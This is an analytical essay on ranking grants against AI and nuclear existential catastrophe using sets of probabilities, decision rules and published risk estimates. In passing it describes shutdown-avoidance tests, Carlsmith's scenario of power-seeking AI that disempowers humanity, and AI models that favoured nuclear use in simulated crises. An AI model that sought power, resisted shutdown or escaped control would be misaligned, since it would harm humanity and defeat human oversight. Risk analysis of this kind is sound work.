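# Ranking AI and nuclear catastrophe with imprecise probabilities: decision rules, incomparability and cluelessness

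## What is being ranked, and why one probability may not be enough

Governments, foundations and private donors spend money to make global catastrophes less likely, but they can't fund work on every danger at once. Nuclear war and artificial intelligence are two of the dangers they have to choose between. A large nuclear exchange could kill hundreds of millions of people, many of them through failed harvests in the following years. With AI, people worry that very capable systems will escape human control, or that someone will use them to mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Choosing between such causes usually starts with a probability for each catastrophe. But there is no series of past AI catastrophes or full-scale nuclear wars from which to estimate a frequency, and the other evidence may be too weak to support a single number.

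A donor has $10 million, enough to fund only one of two proposals. Grant A would pay for work against AI catastrophe, such as tests of whether new models try to avoid shutdown. Grant N would pay for work against nuclear catastrophe, such as better crisis lines between nuclear powers. Both grants are fictional, and every figure for them is illustrative.

### The bigger risk and the better grant

People who ask which cause "comes first" may be asking which catastrophe is more probable, which has the larger expected loss (its probability multiplied by the harm it would do), or which grant would do more expected good. The answer to the last question depends on how far $10 million would lower each risk. One person with fixed opinions can rank the causes differently depending on the question.

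Whether AI or nuclear war ranks as the greater risk can depend on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction, as a 2022 forecasting tournament shows. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters about risks to humanity. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median answers. They gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe of that size. For human extinction, they gave 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear war.

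So nuclear war ranks first by probability of catastrophe. The ranking by expected loss is less clear, because even with the same probabilities it depends on the assumed death toll and on whether future generations count. If a catastrophe short of extinction kills 10% of humanity, the least that the definition allows, a rough calculation with those medians gives an expected loss of about 0.56% of humanity from AI and 0.47% from nuclear war. If it kills 20%, the expected loss is larger for nuclear war, at 0.86% against 0.73% for AI. Also counting the future generations that extinction would prevent puts AI well ahead, by roughly the ratio of the two extinction forecasts, about five to one.

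Expected good per grant depends on more than a risk's probability and harm. Hadshar points out that if no amount of work could change the risk from AI, its size would not matter to a funder. Current spending matters too, because a modest risk that few people work on may be cheap to reduce. The tournament's surveys support this. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. When they asked how to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on any of these risks, superforecasters in the post-tournament survey put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests this is because they thought AI was underfunded at the margin, even though it deserved less money in total.

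Those forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, and AI has changed too much since then for the percentages to be taken as current, but the point about the rankings does not depend on them. A donor with a fixed sum wants to know what it will achieve, so the ranking by expected good per grant should guide spending. From here on, one cause ranks above the other if its grant does more expected good.

### Credence and expected value

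A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is unlikely but quite possible might have a credence of 0.2 in it. The expected value of an option *f* is the average of its possible values, weighted by credence. It is the sum of *p*(*w*) × *f*(*w*) over all the ways *w* that things might turn out, where *p*(*w*) is the credence in *w* and *f*(*w*) is the option's value if *w* happens. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a bet that pays $50 if it rains and costs $4 if it does not. With a credence of 0.2 in rain, the bet's expected value is 0.2 × $50 − 0.8 × $4, or $6.80.

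The same arithmetic works for the grants. Let the donor have a credence of one in a million that grant A will be what prevents an AI catastrophe, and let that catastrophe kill 2 billion people. For grant N, let the credence be two in a million and the toll 800 million. Then:

- Grant A: 1/1,000,000 × 2,000,000,000 lives = 2,000 lives
- Grant N: 2/1,000,000 × 800,000,000 lives = 1,600 lives

Grant A has the higher expected value. But if the donor's credence in grant A's success had been one in two million, its expected value would have been 1,000 lives, and grant N would have ranked higher. It is hard to imagine evidence that would let a donor choose between those two credences.

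The probability of the catastrophe itself is not much easier to estimate. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), estimates of existential risk from AI rest on theoretical argument and expert judgment about unprecedented events, and there is no standard method for producing them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that researchers have become better at writing detailed scenarios of AI catastrophe but have few ways of assigning probabilities to them. Researchers disagree about both the key quantities and the structure of the scenarios.

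When the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, choosing a single best guess may determine which option comes out best. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, describes a gambler who knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The bets on offer include one that pays 4 units on heads and nothing on tails, one that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a cautious one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The tails bet has the highest expected value if the chance of heads is below 40%, the cautious bet if it is between 40% and two thirds, and the heads bet if it is higher. Each of these cases is possible given what the gambler knows, so picking a single probability amounts to picking the bet. Troffaes calls any such pick "necessarily arbitrary".

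### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example of a belief that one number describes badly. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. In the version that Levi (1985) discusses in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, a gambler chooses between bets I and II, and then, separately, between bets III and IV.

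| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose I over II, and IV over III. In both cases they take the bet with known odds, which are 30 winning balls out of 90 for I and 60 out of 90 for IV. But no single assignment of credences gives both chosen bets the higher expected value. A gambler who prefers I to II because of its expected value must think red more probable than black. Preferring IV to III for the same reason requires thinking "black or yellow" more probable than "red or yellow", and therefore black more probable than red, since yellow is in both.

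The choices alone prove little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that some experiments have found the pattern to be rarer than researchers had assumed, and reports a rival explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet has rigged it. The state of belief behind the choices matters more here. The gambler has solid grounds for a credence of exactly one third in red, but no such grounds for an exact credence in black, because any figure from zero to two thirds fits what the gambler knows.

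A gambler who gives black and yellow one third each, having no reason to favor either, has the same credence in black as in red, although only the credence in red rests on a count of the balls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same comparison with two coins. One has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and the gambler knows it is fair. Nobody has tossed the other, and it may be biased to any degree. Giving heads a probability of one half in both cases leaves out this difference in evidence.

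### The representor

The alternative is to describe beliefs with several probabilities at once. Such a belief state is called an imprecise credence, and it suits evidence that does not single out one figure. Philosophers represent a person's imprecise beliefs with a set of probability functions, called that person's representor. Each function assigns a credence to every claim in question and obeys the rules of probability. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, defines the person's confidence in a claim as the set of values that these functions give it.

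Every function in the gambler's representor assigns red a probability of one third. Black's probability ranges from zero to two thirds across the functions, and yellow gets the rest of the two thirds. Each bet therefore has a set of expected values. Bet I is worth $33.33 on every function, while Bet II is worth anywhere from $0 to $66.67. Bet IV, which pays on black or yellow, is worth $66.67 on every function, because the probabilities of the two colors vary but always sum to two thirds. Separate intervals for black and yellow would omit that constraint.

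The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests thinking of the representor as a committee in which each function represents one member's opinions. The analogy helps if we remember that the whole committee represents a single person's state of mind.

Why adopt such a thing? The usual motive is that evidence can be incomplete or conflicting, and that a single number would then go beyond it. Elga describes the incomplete kind with a stranger who pulls objects out of a bag on the street: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, and a smaller tube of toothpaste. How confident should a bystander be that the next object will be toothpaste? Neither 18% nor 54% nor 91% has anything special to recommend it, and the situation has no symmetry to exploit. A less whimsical case, which Elga takes from the literature, is the probability of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. More computing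 power or a sharper mind would not help, because what is missing is evidence. (Elga sets out this reasoning in order to reject it, and argues that a perfectly rational person has a single probability for everything.)

The philosopher James Joyce, in a passage that Elga quotes, concludes that the right response to such evidence is to refrain from assigning precise probabilities rather than to spread them evenly. Mogensen, following Hilary Greaves, similarly says that when evidence is equivocal, a rational person's beliefs may be equivocal too. Levi stresses that this need not come from confusion, since a person can consider the evidence coolly and conclude that a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". John Maynard Keynes had already held in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*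 recounts.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are an example of conflicting evidence. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for a catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, more than five times the superforecasters' figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Accuracy over three years is only weak evidence about forecasts for 2100, and this result gives a donor no reason to drop either number.

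The obvious response, averaging the two, requires an arbitrary choice of weights and can also create a correlation that both sides deny. Suppose one adviser gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, a second adviser gives each 2/3, and both hold that the events are independent, so that learning about one would tell them nothing about the other. The average probability of each event is 1/2, so if the events were independent, both would occur with probability 1/4. But the advisers' own probabilities for both events occurring are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. This is slightly more than 1/4, so averaging has made the events correlated even though both advisers consider them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to argue that a set of probabilities represents disagreement more faithfully than an average can.

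One could fairly object that the ends of the set are arbitrary too, since 2% and 12% may be as made up as 7%. *Should you go with your best guess?* concedes that any exact boundary involves some arbitrary choice, but defends the set as a less arbitrary description than a single probability. That seems right. Still, a verdict that depends on exactly where the set ends is arbitrary in the same way, and a donor should trust it less than one that would stay the same if the set were somewhat wider or narrower.

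### No hidden correct number

For Levi, the set of probabilities in a representor is the person's actual state of belief. No further fact about the person's beliefs picks out one member of the set, and every function in it is permissible for calculating expected values. Levi wrote the 1985 paper largely to correct an easy misreading, which treats the set as a list of guesses at one correct probability. On that reading, the person has, or ought to have, one definite credence inside a "black box", and the set records an outsider's ignorance of what that credence is.

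The urn contains a definite number of black balls, but it does not follow that the gambler ought to have a definite credence in drawing black before seeing inside. The gambler could assign a probability to each possible number of black balls and take the average. Treating every count from 0 to 60 as equally likely gives a credence in black of exactly one third. But those equal weights are themselves precise probabilities, and the gambler has no better grounds for them than for the figure they produce.

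The two readings have different implications for how the gambler should choose. If the gambler has a single hidden credence, consistency requires choosing III over IV after choosing bet I over bet II. Levi finds no such obligation, since a rational person need not use the same function in two separate decisions. *Should you go with your best guess?* distinguishes having a representor from having a precise credence and reporting it cautiously, as when someone believes AI doom is 40% likely, feels unsure of the number, and tells other people "35 to 45%".

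(Levi kept the word "imprecise" for the hidden number and called the other state "indeterminate". Most later writers say "imprecise" for both. Here an imprecise credence is always what Levi called an indeterminate one.)

### Incomparable is different from equal

When credences are sets of probabilities, two options can be incomparable, which cannot happen with single probabilities. Options are incomparable when, given the beliefs and the decision rule in use, neither is better and they are not exactly equally good. This is different from a tie, which is what "neither is better" usually means in ordinary speech. The difference matters a good deal to a donor, and there is a simple way to detect it.

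The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) explains the small-improvement test with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinetist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career, say one paying an extra $500 a year, would have to be better than the musical one, because anything better than one of two equal things is also better than the other. But hardly anyone torn between the two would find that the extra $500 decided the matter, so the careers are not equal.

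Philosophers dispute what the test detects. John Booth, deciding between careers, may face what John Broome regards as vagueness. On this view, "better" has no sharp boundary, and there is no fact about whether one career is better than the other.

(Booth is a made-up chooser.) Ruth Chang holds instead that such careers are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. Under both views, the chooser can't treat the careers as a tie that any small bonus would break, and a donor needs only that result from the test.

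Both grants offer lives saved, so the difficulty in comparing them comes from the probabilities and not, as with law and music, from different kinds of value. Mogensen shows how this difficulty arises under a rule called maximality, by which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability function in the representor. If grant A has the higher expected value on some functions and grant N on others, then neither is better, and they are not equal either.

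The test can be applied to the urn, where bet I is worth $33.33 and bet II is worth between nothing and $66.67, depending on the probability function. If the prize on red rises from $100 to $101, bet I is worth $33.67. That is still more than bet II on some functions and less on others, so the extra dollar has not made bet I the better bet. With a coin known to be fair, by contrast, a $100 bet on heads and a $100 bet on tails are exactly equal, and adding a dollar to the prize for heads makes heads the better bet. A large enough improvement does settle the comparison at the urn, since bet I is worth more than bet II on every function once the prize on red exceeds $200.

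A little more evidence, like a little more money, can be too little to settle a comparison. *Should you go with your best guess?* describes someone who cannot say whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, and who gives a little weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter in favor of one. If the count rose to 40,000, that person would have slightly more evidence for the pause, but hardly enough to conclude that it would lower the risk.

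A small change in the terms can affect a choice between equal options differently from a choice between incomparable ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Suppose another funder offers to add $50,000 to grant A. A donor who thought the grants exactly equal now has a decisive reason to choose grant A, while one who found them incomparable may still have none. This difference counts against the reply, made by some economists and psychologists, that incomparability makes no difference to behavior because the donor has to fund something and the choice reveals a preference.

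Each grant will also have consequences beyond the catastrophe it targets, for as long as there are people, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can weigh these. Cluelessness means having no justified verdict on which of two acts has the better total consequences. The donor therefore faces two questions. The first is whether either grant ranks above the other, or whether they are incomparable, given sets of probabilities that fit the evidence on both catastrophes. The second is whether any ranking still holds once the long-run effects are counted.

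## Building the sets of probabilities for nuclear war and for AI

To build a representor for the two catastrophes, the donor has to specify the event and the time span, list the evidence, decide which probability functions to admit, and record how the two risks vary together. Specifying the event matters because much of the apparent disagreement about AI risk comes from people answering different questions.

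### The event and the years

People in the AI industry call their estimate of the probability of doom "p(doom)". Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some of them mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The estimates also cover different periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a figure above 10% for the next decade, quoted in Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) run to 2120.

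The wording of a question can affect probability estimates more than differences in expert opinion do. In a survey whose results Scribner charts, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the expert forecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The two groups may well differ in outlook, but "catastrophic harm" presumably also includes events far less severe than 800 million deaths.

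For the donor, the relevant event is an existential catastrophe during the rest of this century. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), following Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and any collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. From here on, "AI catastrophe" and "nuclear catastrophe" have this meaning, which is narrower than the one used for the death tolls in the earlier arithmetic.

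Annual probabilities need converting into cumulative ones. A constant risk of 1% a year gives a 63% risk over a hundred years (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 0.1% a year gives about 10%. These conversions are rough because the annual risk from nuclear war or AI is unlikely to be constant.

### How likely a nuclear war is

The only nuclear war was in 1945, but the years since are also evidence. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 10% in every year from 1946 to 2025, the chance of eighty years without one would have been 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. At 1% a year it would have been 45%, and at 0.1% a year 92%. The record is therefore strong evidence against 10% but does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

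Published estimates fit this pattern. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl 2023), a guide for donors from the charity Founders Pledge, combines several forecasts into an annual probability of 0.99%. It cites the engineer Martin Hellman, who suggests around 1%, with bounds of 0.1% and 10%. In early 2024, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 29% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon in war before 2050, which is about 1.3% a year. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all rely on the same eight decades of history.

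Ruhl also warns that the historical record may understate how often nuclear wars occur, because a war that destroyed the civilizations fighting it could leave no one to study the record. Ruhl does not think this invalidates the estimates, since many possible nuclear wars would leave plenty of survivors.

### Whether a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe

There is much less evidence on what happens after a war starts. Nuclear tests produced good data on blast and yield, but they could not show how much soot from burning cities would reach the stratosphere and block sunlight, causing nuclear winter. Two estimates of the soot per kiloton of explosive differ by a factor of nearly 70. The social consequences are even harder to predict, including whether countries would share food or hoard it, at what point civilization would collapse, and whether it would recover. Ruhl concludes that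 anyone who answers such questions is speculating.

The published figures for the worst outcome are correspondingly far apart. Aird (2020) collected many of them in a database. Ord gives 0.1% for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) gave 0.005% for extinction or a permanent collapse within a hundred years.

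Almost all of this disagreement must be about the consequences of a war. If the chance of war is 63% over a century, Ord's figure implies that roughly 1 war in 630 would end in existential catastrophe. The conference median implies 1 in 63, and Pamlin and Armstrong's figure 1 in 12,600.

A 2024 forum estimate is lower than any of these, putting the risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year. Over a century that is 6 in 10 billion, about 1.7 million times smaller than Ord's 1 in 1,000, although Ord's figure covers more than extinction.

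The forum figure is the geometric mean of two numbers. One is a product of three probabilities:

- 1.3% a year that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war
- 4.2% that world food production would then fall below what humanity needs
- one in a million that humanity would then die out

Their product is about 5.5 in 10 billion per year. The other number, about 6 in 100 trillion, comes from fitting curves to combatant deaths in wars between 1816 and 2014 and extending them to a war that kills all of humanity.

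Commenters on the forum objected to nearly every part of this estimate. The one-in-a-million step rests on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. One critic argued that this lifespan is an average over all conditions, whereas the calculation requires the chance of extinction during a global famine. The estimate's author answered that humans are ordinarily much safer than a typical mammal and would face a typical mammal's risk only in a famine. That is a guess, and a donor could reasonably make a very different one.

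The war statistics don't settle the matter either, because more than a hundred of the fitted curves matched the data almost equally well but gave annual extinction risks from zero to 15.7%. A simple power law gave about 1 in 8,200 a year, while a more flexible version of the same curve gave exactly zero. A researcher with twenty years in the field commented that nobody should believe such estimates for the most extreme wars.

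The whole model could also be wrong. Suppose a donor thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model misses something important, and that the true risk would then be one in a million per year. The donor's credence in extinction is then at least one in a billion per year, around 170 times the forum figure. One critic compared this to a program for generating random digits that prints 200 zeros in a row, where a bug is a far better explanation than luck, however carefully someone has calculated the odds of luck.

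The last objection concerns what the event includes. A critic argues that a war that wrecked the leading powers might leave a single dictatorship in charge of advanced AI, or might lead governments to release stored biological weapons. The critic thinks most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect in this way. The person who made the estimate thought the chance that nuclear war would lead to a permanent AI-backed regime could be below 1 in 100 million this century, but also said there had been little research on the question.

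None of this shows that Ord is right, and there are good reasons to think extinction unlikely. By one calculation, the largest first strike any country could launch would destroy an area equal to 3.4% of the world's urban land, and survivors could eat much of the grain that now feeds livestock. But a figure in the trillionths requires more confidence about unprecedented events than anyone has grounds for, and it leaves out the indirect routes to extinction, so it is a poor choice for the bottom of the donor's range.

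### The estimates for AI

For AI there is no counterpart to the eighty years without a nuclear attack, so the estimates come from arguments and from asking people.

Carlsmith's estimate is the clearest example of the first approach. The argument has six premises about the period to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how to gain power.
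2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage.
5. This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each of six premises a credence, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these credences gives the probability that all six hold, which came to about 5% in April 2021. By May 2022 the estimate had risen above 10%.

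A product of six credences is very sensitive to each of them. If every premise has a credence of 60% (an illustration, not Carlsmith's figure), the product is 4.7%. At 70% it is 11.8%, and raising all six credences from 50% to 80% raises the product from 1.6% to 26%.

Surveys give figures of the same order. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the organizers worded their questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four ways. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the fourth. The similar medians show that the answers do not depend on one particular wording, but not that the researchers know the answer. Critics of the survey have objected that being good at building AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects on the world.

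*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* separates its forecasts by the speed of progress. If progress is slow, the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. If progress is rapid, the probability is roughly five times as high. A donor who uses these forecasts still needs a credence in rapid progress. If we take 10% as the forecast under rapid progress and ignore anything between slow and rapid, a credence of one quarter gives an overall probability of 4%, and a credence of three quarters gives 8%.

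Well-known individuals tend to give higher numbers. Scribner's list from September 2026 has Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer, gives no figure but calls AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk complains that a number like 10% makes a claim sound scientific when no data support it. That is a fair criticism of the precision, but not a reason to think the risk is small.

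### What an expert's number leaves out

Two people can report very different probabilities while agreeing about how strong the case for catastrophe is. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than a probability. Lohn considers how confident an observer should be of rolling a star on a six-sided die after seeing only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank.

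One of the six faces certainly has a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two faces certainly have none, so the Plausibility of a star, meaning whatever the evidence does not rule out, is 4/6. An observer asked for a probability might say 1/3, the proportion of stars among the faces already seen. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due entirely to ignorance of the other three faces.

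For AI, Lohn would have each expert divide a total of 1 between certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The expert's probability is then the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An earlier study had compared a group of people concerned about AI, who put its existential risk at 25%, with a group of skeptics, who put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both could have the same Belief:

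| Group | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

In this invented case, the groups agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is but disagree about how much evidence there is against it. The concerned group bases its 25% on almost no evidence. A donor who heard only the two probabilities would not know this.

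The method can give very different results when it combines experts' opinions. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's confidence is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32 and their Plausibility is 1. If the rest is instead confidence that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule, a standard formula, gives 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility. In that same case, Yager's rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming.

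For the die, Belief and Plausibility are also the lowest and highest probabilities that a representor would contain. Lohn warns that this does not hold in general, particularly after someone has combined conflicting opinions. The donor also needs whole probability functions to calculate a grant's expected value, and three numbers per expert don't provide them. The answers to Lohn's questions still help in deciding which functions to include in the representor.

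### Why the spread of opinion is not a representor

A representor describes what one person believes in light of all the evidence. Other people's published estimates are only part of that evidence, so the donor's representor shouldn't simply include everything between the lowest and highest of them. For AI, that would mean a range from below 0.1% to 99.99%.

The width of such a list also depends on who is on it. In early 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk, who were about to attend a meeting on the subject, gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People tend to join this field because they think the risk is high. If Yampolskiy had never shared his estimate, the top of the published range would be lower, even though nothing about AI would be different.

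Agreement among estimates can also mislead. Aird cautions that many of the people in the database had probably seen one another's estimates, so ten similar figures may carry little more information than two or three. If every expert said 10% because it is a round number others use, the spread would be zero but the evidence would be no stronger. Paul Christiano, a researcher in the database, put the expected loss of future value from failing to align AI at about 10%, and added that he would give different numbers if asked again.

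An expert's figure gives the donor a reason to look at the argument behind it. According to Lohn, the concerned group in that earlier study gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, and was willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. The skeptics distrusted such arguments and expected sweeping changes to be slow. A donor who can't dismiss either position has grounds for admitting both high and low functions.

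### How wide the set should be

The philosopher Roger White stated the Chance Grounding Thesis in 2010, and Mogensen discusses it. Under this rule, a person's credences should span every chance that the evidence leaves open. If a coin may be biased to any degree, the credence in heads would cover everything from 0 to 1.

James Joyce answered with a counterexample. An urn contains coins with one black side and one grey side. For every coin with chance *x* of landing grey, there is another with chance 1 − *x*. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. The evidence allows this coin's chance of landing grey to be anything from 0 to 1, so White's rule requires the widest possible credence. But if the urn held just two coins, with chances of 20% and 80%, the probability of grey would be ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = ½. Every further pair also averages one half, so the right credence is precisely one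 half and the rule is false.

White's rule would be useless for AI even if it were true. The evidence leaves open almost any chance of catastrophe, so the donor would have to include nearly every probability between 0 and 1. Joyce's urn counterexample doesn't give the donor a precise figure either, because nothing in the AI case resembles the urn's symmetry. Joyce described White's thesis as the most extreme of a range of positions and did not offer a replacement. Mogensen concedes that there is still no workable theory of how imprecise a person's credences should be, and adds that people can't always tell exactly what their evidence is.

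A discussion titled *What determines membership of the representor in the UEV model?* sets out two possible standards for including a probability function in the set. Under "non-exclusion", the set contains every function that the evidence and the rules of good reasoning do not rule out. Under "positive support", it contains a function only if some actual consideration favors the way of weighing the evidence that it reflects. Non-exclusion tends to produce very wide sets, because thin evidence rules out little. Positive support produces narrower sets and lets the donor explain why each part of the range is included.

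Positive support suits the two grants better, though it won't produce exact limits for the sets. One reply in that discussion points out that nobody has a complete standard for setting credences, whether precise or imprecise. It recommends first trying to choose one probability distribution, then keeping all the candidates whenever the choice among them seems arbitrary. A donor who did this with Carlsmith's argument would keep both 60% and 70% as probabilities for many of the premises.

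The edges of the set remain vague, and Mogensen mentions that the representor could be treated as a fuzzy set, to which functions belong by degrees. A function that gives AI catastrophe a 5% probability might belong fully, one that gives it 20% might belong halfway, and one that gives it 60% hardly at all. In *How to Read a Representor*, Elliott describes two views of the set and finds both limited. The first, a common one, is that the set itself represents vagueness, and each function shows what the person would believe if all their vague beliefs were made precise. The second is that the set records only the comparisons that all its functions share. LeCun's remark about AI and nuclear holocaust is such a comparison, and it could shape a representor without supplying a number.

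The donor can manage with something simpler, which is to repeat each calculation with the ends of the ranges moved outward by a factor of two and see whether the result changes.

### How the two risks vary together

Separate probability ranges for the two risks, even well-chosen ones, would leave out how the risks are linked, which affects the choice. Separate intervals for black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn would have the same problem. AI and nuclear war are linked causally, because AI can make nuclear war more likely.

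Lohn cites an analysis in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Nobody knows how far leaders would defer to such advice, and the simulations resembled the two-sided Cold War more than today's world of several nuclear powers. Still, a donor who takes seriously the possibility that leaders would defer to it should think nuclear war more likely in a future where governments rely heavily on AI. Nuclear war could also change the risk from AI. A large war could destroy the factories that make advanced chips and so delay dangerous AI, or it could leave a less careful government in the lead on AI.

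Suppose a donor's set contains just two probability functions. One gives AI catastrophe 2% and nuclear catastrophe 0.1%, and the other gives them 10% and 0.4%. AI catastrophe is 20 times as probable as nuclear catastrophe under the first function and 25 times as probable under the second. If the donor wrote down only the ranges, 2% to 10% and 0.1% to 0.4%, a reader would have to allow for any combination, and the ratio could be anything from 5 to 100. The ranges alone would therefore make the donor's opinion look much less definite than it is.

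Nuclear risk can also depend on AI in a way that the two percentages don't show. Suppose two probability functions both give nuclear catastrophe a probability of 0.3%. On the first, none of that risk comes from AI. On the second, there is an even chance that governments will give AI a large role in nuclear decisions, and the risk is 0.5% if they do and 0.1% if they don't, which averages 0.3%. Work that made AI systems safer might lower the nuclear risk on the second function but would not change it on the first. So the donor has to record, for each function, how much of the nuclear risk comes from AI. To avoid double counting, the donor counts a nuclear war that begins because of AI only as a nuclear catastrophe, and treats any reduction in that risk from grant A as a side effect of the grant.

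### The ranges for the two grants

In the running example, the donor's credence in an AI catastrophe this century ranges from 1% to 20%, and the credence in a nuclear catastrophe from 0.05% to 0.5%. These illustrative ranges are close to many published figures, but no one has derived them from the evidence. The table compares them with estimates from people who considered both risks. The first three estimates, which come from Aird's database, and the superforecasters' medians from the 2022 tournament are now dated.

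| Estimate | Event | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years | 0–10% | 0.005% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Donor (illustrative) | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 1–20% | 0.05–0.5% |

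The AI range includes both of Carlsmith's figures, the researchers' median of 5%, and Hinton's 10% to 20%. It leaves out the skeptics' 0.1%, the concerned group's 25%, and the top of Amodei's range. Its lower end is also above the superforecasters' 0.38%, which covered only extinction, not a permanent loss of control. A donor who finds the skeptics' reasons convincing should extend the range downward.

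The nuclear range runs from half of Ord's figure to five times it. Ord meant the figure to show only the right order of magnitude, so a tenfold range is consistent with it. If the annual chance of nuclear war is 1%, the probability of one by 2100 is a little over one half, and the range implies that between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 such wars would be existential catastrophes. The 2008 survey's 1% is above the range, while Pamlin and Armstrong's figure and the forum estimate are below it.

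The donor allows every combination of the two figures. High AI risk may go with high nuclear risk if governments hand military decisions to AI, or with low nuclear risk if the main danger is that AI systems escape control without any war. AI catastrophe is then between 2 and 400 times as probable as nuclear catastrophe. It is therefore more probable on every function in the representor, but the donor cannot rank the grants from that alone.

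## Comparing one AI grant with one nuclear grant

The higher probability of AI catastrophe would favor grant A if $10 million removed the same share of either risk. But the shares may differ, and there is even less evidence on how much of a risk a grant removes than on the risk itself.

### One test for two options

Maximality forbids an option only if a single rival has a higher expected value on every probability function. E-admissibility permits an option only if it has the highest expected value, alone or tied, on at least one probability function.

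In a choice between two options, as Troffaes points out, the rules always agree. If there is no function on which grant N comes first or ties for first, then grant A must be ahead on all of them. Both rules therefore forbid grant N in exactly the same cases. (A third option can separate the rules, because different rivals may beat grant N on different functions.)

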